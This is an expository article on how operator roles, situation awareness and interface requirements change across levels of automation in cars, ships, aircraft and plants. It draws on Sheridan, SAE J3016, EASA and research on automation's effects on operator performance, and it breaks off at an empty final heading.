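# Human-machine interface requirements at different degrees of autonomy in cyber-physical systems

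## Cyber-physical systems and the people who operate them

A cyber-physical system is a system in which computers sense and control a physical process through feedback. Examples include cars, aircraft, ships, power plants, factory robots and many medical devices. Most have an operator, who controls the system, supervises it or stands by to intervene. The operator and the system exchange information and instructions through the human-machine interface, which consists of displays, alerts and controls. Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person could perform. As engineers automate more functions, the operator's job changes, and the existing interface may no longer suit it.

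### The control loop

A car that keeps its own lane and distance on a motorway has all the parts of such a system. Cameras and radar measure the car's position between the lane markings and the gap to the vehicle ahead. A computer compares these measurements with the lane centre and the chosen gap, then sends corrections to the steering, motor and brakes. As the car slows or turns, its position and the gap change, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

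A ship on autopilot runs the same loop with a compass and a rudder, but its hull responds far more slowly. In a power plant, the sensors measure temperatures and pressures, and the actuators are valves and pumps. In *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008), the computer scientist Edward Lee writes that the computation and the physical process in such systems usually affect each other.

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, defines these systems a little more broadly. It requires a flow of decisions and a flow of either measurements or actions, so a network that only measures and decides would qualify. The complete loop of measurement, decision and action matters most for operators, because automation can take over any part of it. NIST also distinguishes several roles for people, who may control the system or share control of it, use it, consume its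 output, or be what it measures and acts upon. On the motorway, the driver has the first of these roles and a motorcyclist in the next lane has the last, with no display or controls.

Unlike most office software, cyber-physical systems often have to meet deadlines. A half-second pause in a word processor does no harm, but a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres in that time. That is the maximum speed for automated lane keeping under the 2022 amendments recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Lee points out that a program written in the C programming language can execute perfectly and still fail the system by missing a deadline. C has no way to express how long a computation may take, so a late answer does not count as an error. Lee reports that a manufacturer planning to produce an aircraft with electronic flight controls for fifty years has to buy a fifty-year supply of the same microprocessor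 at once, to keep the timing it has tested.

Physical actions are also hard to reverse. Unlike a deletion in a text editor, a collision or a ship running aground cannot be undone. Operators therefore cannot safely learn what a control does by trying it during real operation, as people do with a new phone, and they benefit from seeing the likely result of a command before they give it.

Unlike a frozen spreadsheet, a cyber-physical system can be dangerous when it stops. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it, a ship without propulsion drifts with wind and current, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. Designers therefore have to plan a fallback for when the automation can no longer do its task. Either a person takes over or the system brings itself to a safer state, which may not mean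 switching off.

### Supervisory control

When a computer closes the control loop, the person supervises the computer, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines it strictly as one or more people setting the initial conditions for, occasionally adjusting, and receiving information from a computer that itself closes a control loop through sensors and actuators. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the car, the driver chooses a speed and a following distance, and the computer makes the hundreds of small corrections that hold them.

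Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps, which the motorway driver also goes through:

1. Planning: the driver decides where to go and whether to use the automation on this stretch.
2. Instructing: the driver switches it on and sets the speed.
3. Monitoring: the driver watches how the car behaves and makes small changes, such as a longer gap in rain.
4. Intervening: the driver brakes or steers when the automation handles something badly.
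5. Learning: the driver remembers that it struggled at a certain junction and plans differently next time.

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons reach the next plan later still. Sheridan, in *Automation*, gives a similar list but makes diagnosis a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This is useful for interface design because a ship's officer who sees a warning lamp still has to find out what is wrong before choosing a remedy, and that may take most of the available time.

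Supervision can be as simple as Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses a button to reverse the closing doors. Unlike manual control, supervision comes in bursts and depends more on judgement than on practised hand-eye movements. It also puts a computer between the person and the process. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that supervisors who see and act only through a computer may be unable to tell whether it is using fresh measurements to correct itself or carrying out a command without them. A driver can look through the windscreen as well as at the displays, but a power plant's control room crew cannot see the reactor core directly, so an error in the displays can go unnoticed for longer.

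The division of work between supervisor and computer can depend on how severe an event is. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a nuclear plant where an extreme abnormality electronically triggers safeguards that insert boron rods and inject coolant, and the operators take the follow-up actions. With less threatening failures, the operators manage the whole event. Their displays therefore have to support both following up on automatic actions and managing an event themselves. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy justified keeping people in charge of non-routine situations on the grounds that engineers could not write down the goals and equations for them, and that people handled them far better than any computer-based optimal controller. Rules for automated lane keeping now require the car to manage failures itself while the function is active, though only on certain roads and in certain conditions.

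### The operator's changing role

Autonomy is the extent to which a system senses, decides and acts without a person's input in a particular task and set of conditions. As autonomy increases, the operator's role changes. Several numbered scales describe the steps, but the roles are easy to recognise in cars.

In manual control, a person closes the control loop. For example, a driver looks at the road, judges the gap, and presses the pedals. Warnings may help, but the car does not take over if the driver stops steering.

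A driver using a driver control assistance system hands over steering and speed but must still supervise the automation. Under the rules for these systems on EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, they support the driver and never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for control. Drivers have to notice the automation's mistakes themselves, because the systems are not designed on the assumption that the automation will detect them.

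A standby may do something else but must respond when the system requests it. The same rules allow this only with automated driving systems, which by definition can handle every situation reasonably expected within their operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated function is designed to work. UN Regulation No. 157 covers one such system, automated lane keeping. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes it as the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must be able to stop itself.

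The difference between watching and standing by is the hardest one to see from the driver's seat, because in both cases the car steers, keeps its distance and leaves the driver's feet idle. The driver cannot tell from the car's motion whether looking at a film is allowed or dangerous, so the interface has to make this clear.

A remote helper assists an automated system from another location. For example, a driverless car may come up behind a broken-down lorry, and its software may be unable to determine whether to cross a solid line to get past. A person in an operations centre then looks at the camera images and approves a path. The fast control loop for steering and braking runs on board the car, so a delay in the radio link delays the helper's decision but does not make the steering unstable. However, the helper starts each case knowing little about what came before it.

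Finally, a system may have no operator at all. Passengers still choose the destination, technicians still do repairs, and somebody decides whether the fleet goes out in a snowstorm, so people still do some of the planning and learning even when nobody monitors or intervenes. Sheridan wrote that automation "has not replaced people and never will". That is still plausible for whole organisations, but it is not a safe guide for the driver's job, since a system without an operator has to manage hazards itself. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) states that, without a human in the loop, the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) must guarantee that the system controls hazardous situations at least as well as a human operator would.

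Engineers often use shorter labels. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, which rely on people for decisions at key points, from human-on-the-loop systems, which run more independently while a person supervises and can take control. In human-machine teaming, people and machines pursue shared goals as partners. The label "on the loop" blurs a distinction that matters a good deal for interfaces. It fits a driver who must watch the road better than one who may read until the car requests help, because the second driver is not supervising anything.

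A person can move back and forth between roles, or hold two at once. On a single trip, a driver may drive manually up the slip road, stand by on the motorway and drive manually again at the exit. A ship's officer may supervise the autopilot while keeping watch for small boats. Damm and colleagues describe a general shift from low-level control to joint analysis, reasoning and planning. However, a person who serves as the fallback still needs the low-level skill.

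### Situation awareness

Whatever their role, a person who has to act needs to know what is going on. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. The most common definition comes from Mica Endsley, who developed it for military aviation in the 1980s. *When is more actually better?* (De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on driving that Endsley co-wrote, quotes this definition. A person has situation awareness when they perceive the things around them within some stretch of space and time, understand what those things mean, and can project "their status in the near future".

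The definition contains three levels. Suppose the motorway car is approaching roadworks.

- Level 1, perception: the driver sees brake lights ahead, a yellow sign, a car coming up fast in the next lane, and the symbol which indicates that the automation is on.
- Level 2, comprehension: the driver understands that the lane is about to close and that the automation cannot handle temporary lane markings.
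- Level 3, projection: the driver expects to have to steer within some twenty seconds, and expects the faster car to be alongside by then, just where the gap would be.

A driver can fail to perceive, understand or predict the situation. A driver who never sees the roadworks sign needs a more noticeable cue, but a brighter sign will not help one who sees it and does not know that the automation is not designed for roadworks. The automation is also part of the situation, so the driver has to perceive, understand and predict its state, limits and next action as well as the other traffic.

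Researchers disagree about what situation awareness is. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002), written for the US aviation regulator, mentions a journal issue in which nine articles gave nine different definitions. Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge about a changing situation, separate from the mental work of acquiring it. Adams, Tenney and Pew, whose account the review also covers, include both the knowledge and the continuing search for information. John Flach raises the more damaging objection that the concept invites circular reasoning, because people infer from an operator's wrong response that the operator lost awareness, and then explain the response by the loss of awareness. Endsley's definition can avoid this circularity if researchers measure what operators know independently of how well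 they perform. It also suits design work, because a designer can write down and check a statement such as "the driver knows that the lane closes ahead".

Two measures of situation awareness recur throughout the research. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays, asks the operator questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate ten aspects of their experience, grouped into demands on attention, supply of attention and understanding. The two techniques measure different things because self-ratings follow people's confidence more closely than their knowledge.

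### Knowledge, action and time

Good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. De Zwart and colleagues call the link probabilistic because people with poor awareness may escape an accident by luck, and because skill, training and system design all affect what people do with what they know. A driver may understand the roadworks perfectly and still have too few seconds to change lanes. Interface requirements for a given role must therefore cover not only what the person must know, but also what they must be able to do and what they have time for.

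Sheridan and Hennessy gave an early account of what a supervisor's interface should provide. Because no supervisor can follow every event in a complex system, the ideal system would present only the information appropriate to a decision, in the most understandable form. It would draw attention to conditions that may need action and suggest options, or at least set out their likely results. This is a sensible starting point, but the main difficulty is determining what information is appropriate, since the decision changes with the circumstances. De Zwart and colleagues cite an experiment by Van den Beukel and Van der Voort that compared three interface concepts for drivers. The concept that did best in hazardous scenarios, such as complex roads, did worst in critical ones where the driver had to intervene, such as when a vehicle cut in.

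The information a person needs also depends on their role, even with the same car and the same roadworks. A supervising driver should have been watching the traffic slow down and mainly needs to know that the automation will not be able to cope. A standby who has been watching a film has to find the sign, the closing lane and the faster car, work out what they mean, and get their hands and feet to the controls. If that takes eight seconds at 130 km/h, the car covers almost 290 metres. A remote helper needs the same facts about the road, as well as the age of the camera picture, and can help only if the car has somewhere safe to wait for the reply.

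## Schemes for describing how autonomy is divided

Engineers and regulators have usually wanted numbered scales, although words are enough to distinguish drivers, supervisors, standbys and remote helpers. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale lists ten ways to divide a job between the operator and a computer.

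### Ten levels and four stages

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
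6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

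Suppose a ship's computer detects a fishing boat ahead and plans a change of course. At level 5 the ship turns only if the officer presses a button, while at level 6 it turns after a countdown unless the officer cancels. If the officer has stepped away from the bridge, the ship holds its course at level 5 and turns at level 6, so the two levels need different alerts. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work and only its reporting changes, so this part of the scale describes the display as much as the automation.

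The ten levels mostly concern choosing and carrying out an action, and they barely cover the collection and interpretation of information. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model with four stages, which follow the steps by which people process information:

- Information acquisition is sensing and registering data, as when a car's radar picks up a lorry.
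- Information analysis is interpreting the data, for example by calculating that the gap to the lorry will close in six seconds.
- Action selection is choosing what to do, such as braking rather than changing lanes.
- Action implementation is doing it, here by applying the brakes.

Each stage has its own level of autonomy, so a system is described by a set of levels instead of a single one. These levels can vary fairly independently. A computer may make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or the doctor may make the diagnosis and let a computer choose the dose.

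Profiles can be used to compare how automated two systems are. System B has a higher degree of automation than system A if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. If each stage scores 0 for no automation, 1 for low and 2 for high, plain cruise control gets roughly (1, 0, 1, 1), because it measures the car's own speed and adjusts the motor to hold it. Adaptive cruise control also measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and can brake, so it gets something like (2, 1, 2, 2). It has a higher degree of automation because it scores higher at every stage.

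A night-vision system can find pedestrians in the dark, work out which of them may step into the road and highlight them on a screen. It does nothing to the car's motion, so its profile is (2, 2, 0, 0). It scores higher than plain cruise control at the first two stages and lower at the last two. Its total is higher, 4 to 3, but if the last two stages count double, cruise control scores higher, 5 to 4. We cannot determine by measurement which weighting is right, because the levels are ranks with no defined distance between them. A finding that more automation has some effect on operators cannot be applied to such a pair, since neither system is more automated overall.

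### Driving levels

The best-known scheme is J3016, from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. SAE first issued it in January 2014, and the current edition still appears to be *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021). The scheme's six levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to events, and who is the fallback.

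| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Car does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | Car | Person | Person |
| 3 | Car | Car | Person, when the car asks |
| 4 | Car, within its operational design domain | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

The car takes over monitoring the road at Level 3, and at Level 4 it also takes over the fallback when the feature can't continue driving. A level describes a feature while it is in use, so one car can be at Level 3 on the motorway and Level 1 after the exit. The level also reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a feature designed to need a supervising driver is at Level 2 even if it has driven for a year without a mistake.

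SAE and the International Organization for Standardization revised the levels of driving automation in 2021, clarifying the line between Levels 3 and 4 and adding terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). These terms include remote assistance and remote driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers or brakes in real time, so any delay in the radio link delays their control of the vehicle.

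The scheme omits much that matters to interface designers. SAE International excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, because they do not take over any of the driving, and emergency braking, because it acts only for a moment. A Level 0 car may therefore have a dozen different alarms, and two Level 2 cars may have very different displays. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report on the standard's first ten years, describes how J3016 began with technical terms and later expanded to recognise human roles.

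### AI levels in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation more by its authority than by its tasks. EASA (2026) lists four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with a user or any link to a decision. Level 1 systems help a person to gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The Level 3 guidance is the newest and is not yet final. EASA released it for comment in June 2026, and it covers operations in which the human user is at a remote site or absent altogether.

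EASA's 2024 guidance subdivides Levels 1 to 3, and the boundaries it draws reflect the agency's priorities. Authority here means being able to decide without the other party's approval.

- Level 1A improves the information that a person sees, and Level 1B supports a choice, for example by proposing a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm.
- At Level 2A the system can act by itself, but the user can check every decision and keeps full authority. A pilot can abandon an automatic landing and go around.
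- At Level 2B the user has partial authority. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot and can renegotiate who does what during the flight.
- At Level 3A the user has limited authority and uses it when alerted, like a person who oversees a fleet of drones and ends the flight of one that has a problem.
- At Level 3B there is no user to override the system.

EASA uses a system's level to decide which requirements an applicant has to meet, not to describe what a pilot is doing at a given moment. The level is therefore fixed at the system's highest capability, even though the automation in use may change between phases of a flight. An applicant who is unsure between two levels must assume the higher one.

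The same level number means different things in different schemes. Level 3 is a suggestion from the computer in Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a car with a person standing by to take over in SAE's, and a system with full authority in EASA's. A requirement that mentions "Level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scheme.

### One car with three allocations

The motorway car from earlier can show how to derive interface requirements from an allocation. It travels at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, and the driver can choose adaptive cruise control, supervised steering and speed control, or automated driving with the driver as standby. For each option, the designer can ask what may go wrong, who will detect it and how long the person has to respond.

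With adaptive cruise control, the driver steers and so is already looking at the road. The main danger is a vehicle ahead that brakes harder than the cruise control can. Suppose the gap is two seconds, or 72 metres, the other vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the cruise control immediately brakes at its limit of 3.5 m/s². The other vehicle stops after 82 metres, which leaves the driver's car 154 metres in which to stop. If the driver waits *t* seconds before also braking at 8 m/s², the car needs

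36.1*t* − 1.75*t*² + (36.1 − 3.5*t*)²/16 metres.

This reaches 154 metres when *t* is about 4.5 seconds. Without help from the cruise control, the driver would have had two seconds. The display should show whether the car has detected the vehicle ahead, because the driver gets the extra time only if it has.

In the supervised setting, the car steers as well. Suppose it follows an old lane marking that runs one degree away from the correct lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. It drifts sideways at 0.63 metres per second and crosses the line after about 1.3 seconds. The driver has to notice and correct the drift within that time, probably without a warning, since the car's software treats the old marking as the correct one. The driver's hands must therefore be on the wheel or very close to it, and an ordinary turn of the wheel must override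 the automation without a button press.

A standby cannot respond in 1.3 seconds, so the car has to detect the problem itself and keep driving while the person gets ready. The car travels 289 metres in the eight seconds assumed earlier. If the person does not respond, braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, so the car must recognise the roadworks about 450 metres ahead. Car cameras and radar are usually not reliable at that distance, so the designer needs a map or radio message that gives the location of the roadworks, or a lower speed. SAE also expects a Level 3 standby to respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even if the car issues no request. A seat or headset that isolates the person from the car's movements would make such a failure harder to notice.

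| | Adaptive cruise control (SAE Level 1) | Supervised steering and speed (SAE Level 2) | Automated driving with a standby (SAE Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Car senses the vehicle ahead; driver watches everything | Car senses lane and traffic; driver watches everything | Car |
| Information analysis | Car calculates the gap; driver judges the rest | Car calculates position and gap; driver judges whether it is right | Car, including its own limits |
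| Action selection | Car chooses speed; driver chooses path | Car, unless the driver overrules it | Car |
| Action implementation | Car accelerates and brakes; driver steers | Car | Car |
| Information the person needs | Set speed and gap; whether the car has detected the vehicle ahead | Also the lane the car is following, conditions it handles badly, and a reminder to keep watching | Whether looking away is allowed; then the request, its reason, the time left and the traffic around the car |
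| Controls the person needs | Steering wheel, pedals, speed and gap settings | Wheel and pedals that override at once; an off switch | Wheel and pedals within reach; an unmistakable way to accept control |
| Time to respond in the example | About 4.5 seconds to brake | About 1.3 seconds to steer | About 8 seconds, which the car must provide |

As the car does more of the driving, the time a person has to respond first falls and then rises. A person supervising the car must respond fastest, despite having very little to do. A person who is only standing by has an easier task, but only because the car's sensors and software must meet a much harder requirement.

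### The dispute over levels as a design tool

Some researchers think that designers should not start from levels of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out that "autonomy" covers two properties. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers could do more without help than NASA allowed, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences, and a large team of engineers managed them in detail. It is more dangerous to leave a machine free to act in a situation it cannot handle. A single scale of autonomy does not distinguish these cases.

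Bradshaw and colleagues also report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems of using autonomy. A mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and the division of work can differ between functions and change during the mission. Four-stage profiles partly address this because they separate the functions.

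Tables that assign each task to either the person or the machine leave out how the two depend on each other. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automating a subtask creates new dependencies between them. At SAE Level 2, for example, the car steers and the driver watches. The driver cannot supervise well without knowing what the car is about to do, and the car should not keep steering without some sign that the driver is watching. Both needs are central to the interface, yet a designer can fill in every cell of the table correctly and still leave out the communication they require. This seems to me the most serious objection to using such tables for interface design.

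Practical experience also counts against rigid scales. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written a simple hierarchy of levels into their cockpit policies and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that do not form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

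Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the experimental support. Only four of the 18 experiments combined in a much-cited meta-analysis used participants other than students, and those four show no consistent effect of more automation. This is a good reason for caution in applying laboratory results to a nuclear control room. It is weaker evidence that levels of automation make no difference there, because the comparison counts every statistically insignificant result as no effect, and small experiments with scarce professionals often produce such results.

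According to Jamieson and Skraaning, David Kaber, an industrial engineer who helped develop earlier level schemes, finds levels handy and would keep them until there is a replacement. They reply, correctly, that lacking an alternative does not improve a poor prediction. Kaber's better argument for levels is his proposal to describe how people respond at each one, in normal and abnormal conditions, with SAE's levels as a first example. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) recommends levels for the concept phase, when a team is comparing possible divisions of work. Once detailed design begins, he adds methods such as Johnson's co-active design, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other.

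According to Kaber's summary, Wickens replied that the degree of automation emerges from the combination of stages and levels, and that the models need to be both simplified and elaborated to account for sudden changes in how people respond. One such change may come when automation moves from interpreting information to choosing actions. If so, knowing whether a system only interprets information or also chooses actions is more useful to a designer than placing it on a ten-point scale.

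If the car in the motorway example is at SAE Level 2, a designer can infer that the driver must watch the road, that the automation may fail without warning and that the driver must be able to override it at once. The designer cannot infer the 1.3 seconds from the level, because that figure depends on the speed, the lane width and the angle of the drift. At 50 km/h, the same error at the same level gives the driver 3.3 seconds. A level can therefore help identify the person's role and rule out some interfaces early, but the designer still has to work through the particular failures and what the person and machine need from each other in each one.

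## What more automation does to awareness and performance

In the motorway example, a supervising driver had about 1.3 seconds to notice and correct a steering error. That calculation assumes the driver is watching the road and can still steer well. Automation may make both less likely, because it gives people less to do and less practice. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and researchers disagree about how far it applies to professional operators.

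### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of the problem. It deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and the designer still leaves the operator every task that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them. Typically, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

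Operators need manual skill to take over from automation. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output goes smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. The difference is largely in knowing how much to adjust and when, and people lose this skill without practice. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may therefore perform like a beginner.

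An operator who is out of practice has to wait for the result of each action instead of anticipating it. If the output starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. The plant probably is faulty, since that is usually why the operator took over. Bainbridge concludes that a person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have the opposite.

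Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge, which also fades. People find it easier to recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that people would retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

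Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who has to take over suddenly cannot do this and must make the first decisions with very little information. The driver in the earlier example had been watching a film and had eight seconds to take over.

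Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor an automated system reliably, even though monitoring looks easier than taking over. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster and with more data than a person can, the operator cannot check its work step by step as it runs and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

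Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank has a slow leak, and a controller keeps the level constant by opening the inlet valve a little further every hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to manage. Bainbridge recommended that automation monitor for unusual changes of this kind and that it fail obviously rather than gradually.

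Her remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. For slower failures, well-practised manual responses can buy time. Operators can keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or by training on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. Operators of very reliable systems get the least experience of real faults, so the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training.

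*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits these arguments after three decades and concludes that the problems remain, although technology has become faster and more reliable.

### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process closely enough to intervene well. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions in a specialised field, and comparing different levels of operator control. After the expert system failed, participants made decisions more slowly, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

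This loss may occur because people stop paying attention, receive different feedback from the system, or process information passively. Endsley and Kiris considered passive processing the most likely cause in their experiment. A person who has to choose a route must work out what the information means, but someone who is given a route can look at the same information without interpreting it. If Endsley and Kiris are right, a louder alert can bring back the operator's attention but not the understanding that comes from making decisions.

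*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes what Endsley calls the automation conundrum, in which adding automation and making it more reliable both reduce the chance that the people overseeing it will notice critical information and be able to take over. Her figures for self-driving test cars help show how this happens. Google's cars, later Waymo's, drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. At these rates, someone covering 10,000 miles a year would have gone from about eight takeovers a year to fewer than two, with less practice and less reason to keep watching.

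Endsley's model of how people oversee autonomous systems, first published in 2017, connects automation to awareness in three ways:

- **Trust and attention.** Reliable automation earns trust, so operators give more of their attention to other tasks and check it less often.
- **Feedback.** Automation can remove information, whether or not the designer intended it. A driver whose car does the steering may no longer feel through the wheel that the road is slippery.
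- **Engagement.** Operators who watch decisions instead of making them process the information less actively.

Poor awareness makes operators slower to detect a problem, understand it and take over. Designers can address this by improving the interface, for example by making the automation's actions and reasons visible, by changing what the automation does, or by changing how detailed the operator's commands are. Endsley's options for these commands range from manual control through programmed steps and prepared "plays" to setting a goal. Setting a goal takes the least work but also involves the operator least in how the system achieves it.

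The conundrum describes what happens when an operator has to intervene. It does not imply that more reliable systems are more dangerous overall, because their operators have to intervene less often. To choose between two designs, an engineer needs to know both how often operators will have to intervene and how much worse they perform after a failure.

### The lumberjack effect

More automation should improve performance in routine operation but worsen it after a failure. Researchers often call this trade-off the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) explains that the tree stands while the automation is correct and falls when the automation fails.

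The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mostly with students, that came up in the dispute over levels. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends it. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are exactly opposite. For example, if the most automated of three designs produced the best performance and the other two tied, tau would be +.82.

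| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the individual experiments vary a good deal. Only one of the 16 found worse routine performance with more automation. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The workload result is the weakest, with a test statistic of −1.28 that falls short of the researchers' critical value of −1.36. Two experiments found much higher workload with more automation, perhaps because people had to monitor and manage the automation as well as do the task.

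These correlations measure how consistent the effects are, but not their size. If more automation delays recovery from a failure, a one-second delay counts the same as a one-minute delay, as long as both are statistically significant. A designer therefore cannot use the correlation of −.34 to calculate how many extra seconds an operator will need.

The meta-analysis also suggested that the trade-off becomes much stronger when automation moves from interpreting information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared designs on both sides of this boundary, the average correlation with degree of automation was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation, which resembles Endsley and Kiris's, is that operators who still choose the actions have to keep up with the situation, and that people generally remember what they produce themselves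 better than what others give them.

However, the −.90 rests on just two of the six experiments, the only ones that measured how people performed the task by hand after the automation broke down. Their correlations were −.82 and −1. Both experiments came from the same research group in Berlin, two of whose members also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysts also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, while searching for factors that might strengthen the trade-off. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis that fits a well-known effect in memory research, but the large correlation makes it look far better established than it is.

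*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared designs on either side of the boundary in a newer experiment with many more people. In a simulation, 204 students worked as air traffic controllers. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs would come too close and then intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved such conflicts itself by ordering one of the aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed six.

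Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. In that time, an aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles, about a third of the separation that the simulation required. This delay supports part of the lumberjack effect, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The more automated group reported a slightly lower workload, but this difference was not significant either.

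Students were more likely to miss a conflict when the workload they reported during the task had risen above their own average, which complicates the idea that people fail because they have too little to do. With the more automated system, those who felt more engaged in the task responded faster, as Endsley's model would predict. Both groups experienced a failure in one of every five conflicts. Operators of highly reliable systems may go months without one, so the experiment probably underestimates how much a failure would surprise them.

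### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

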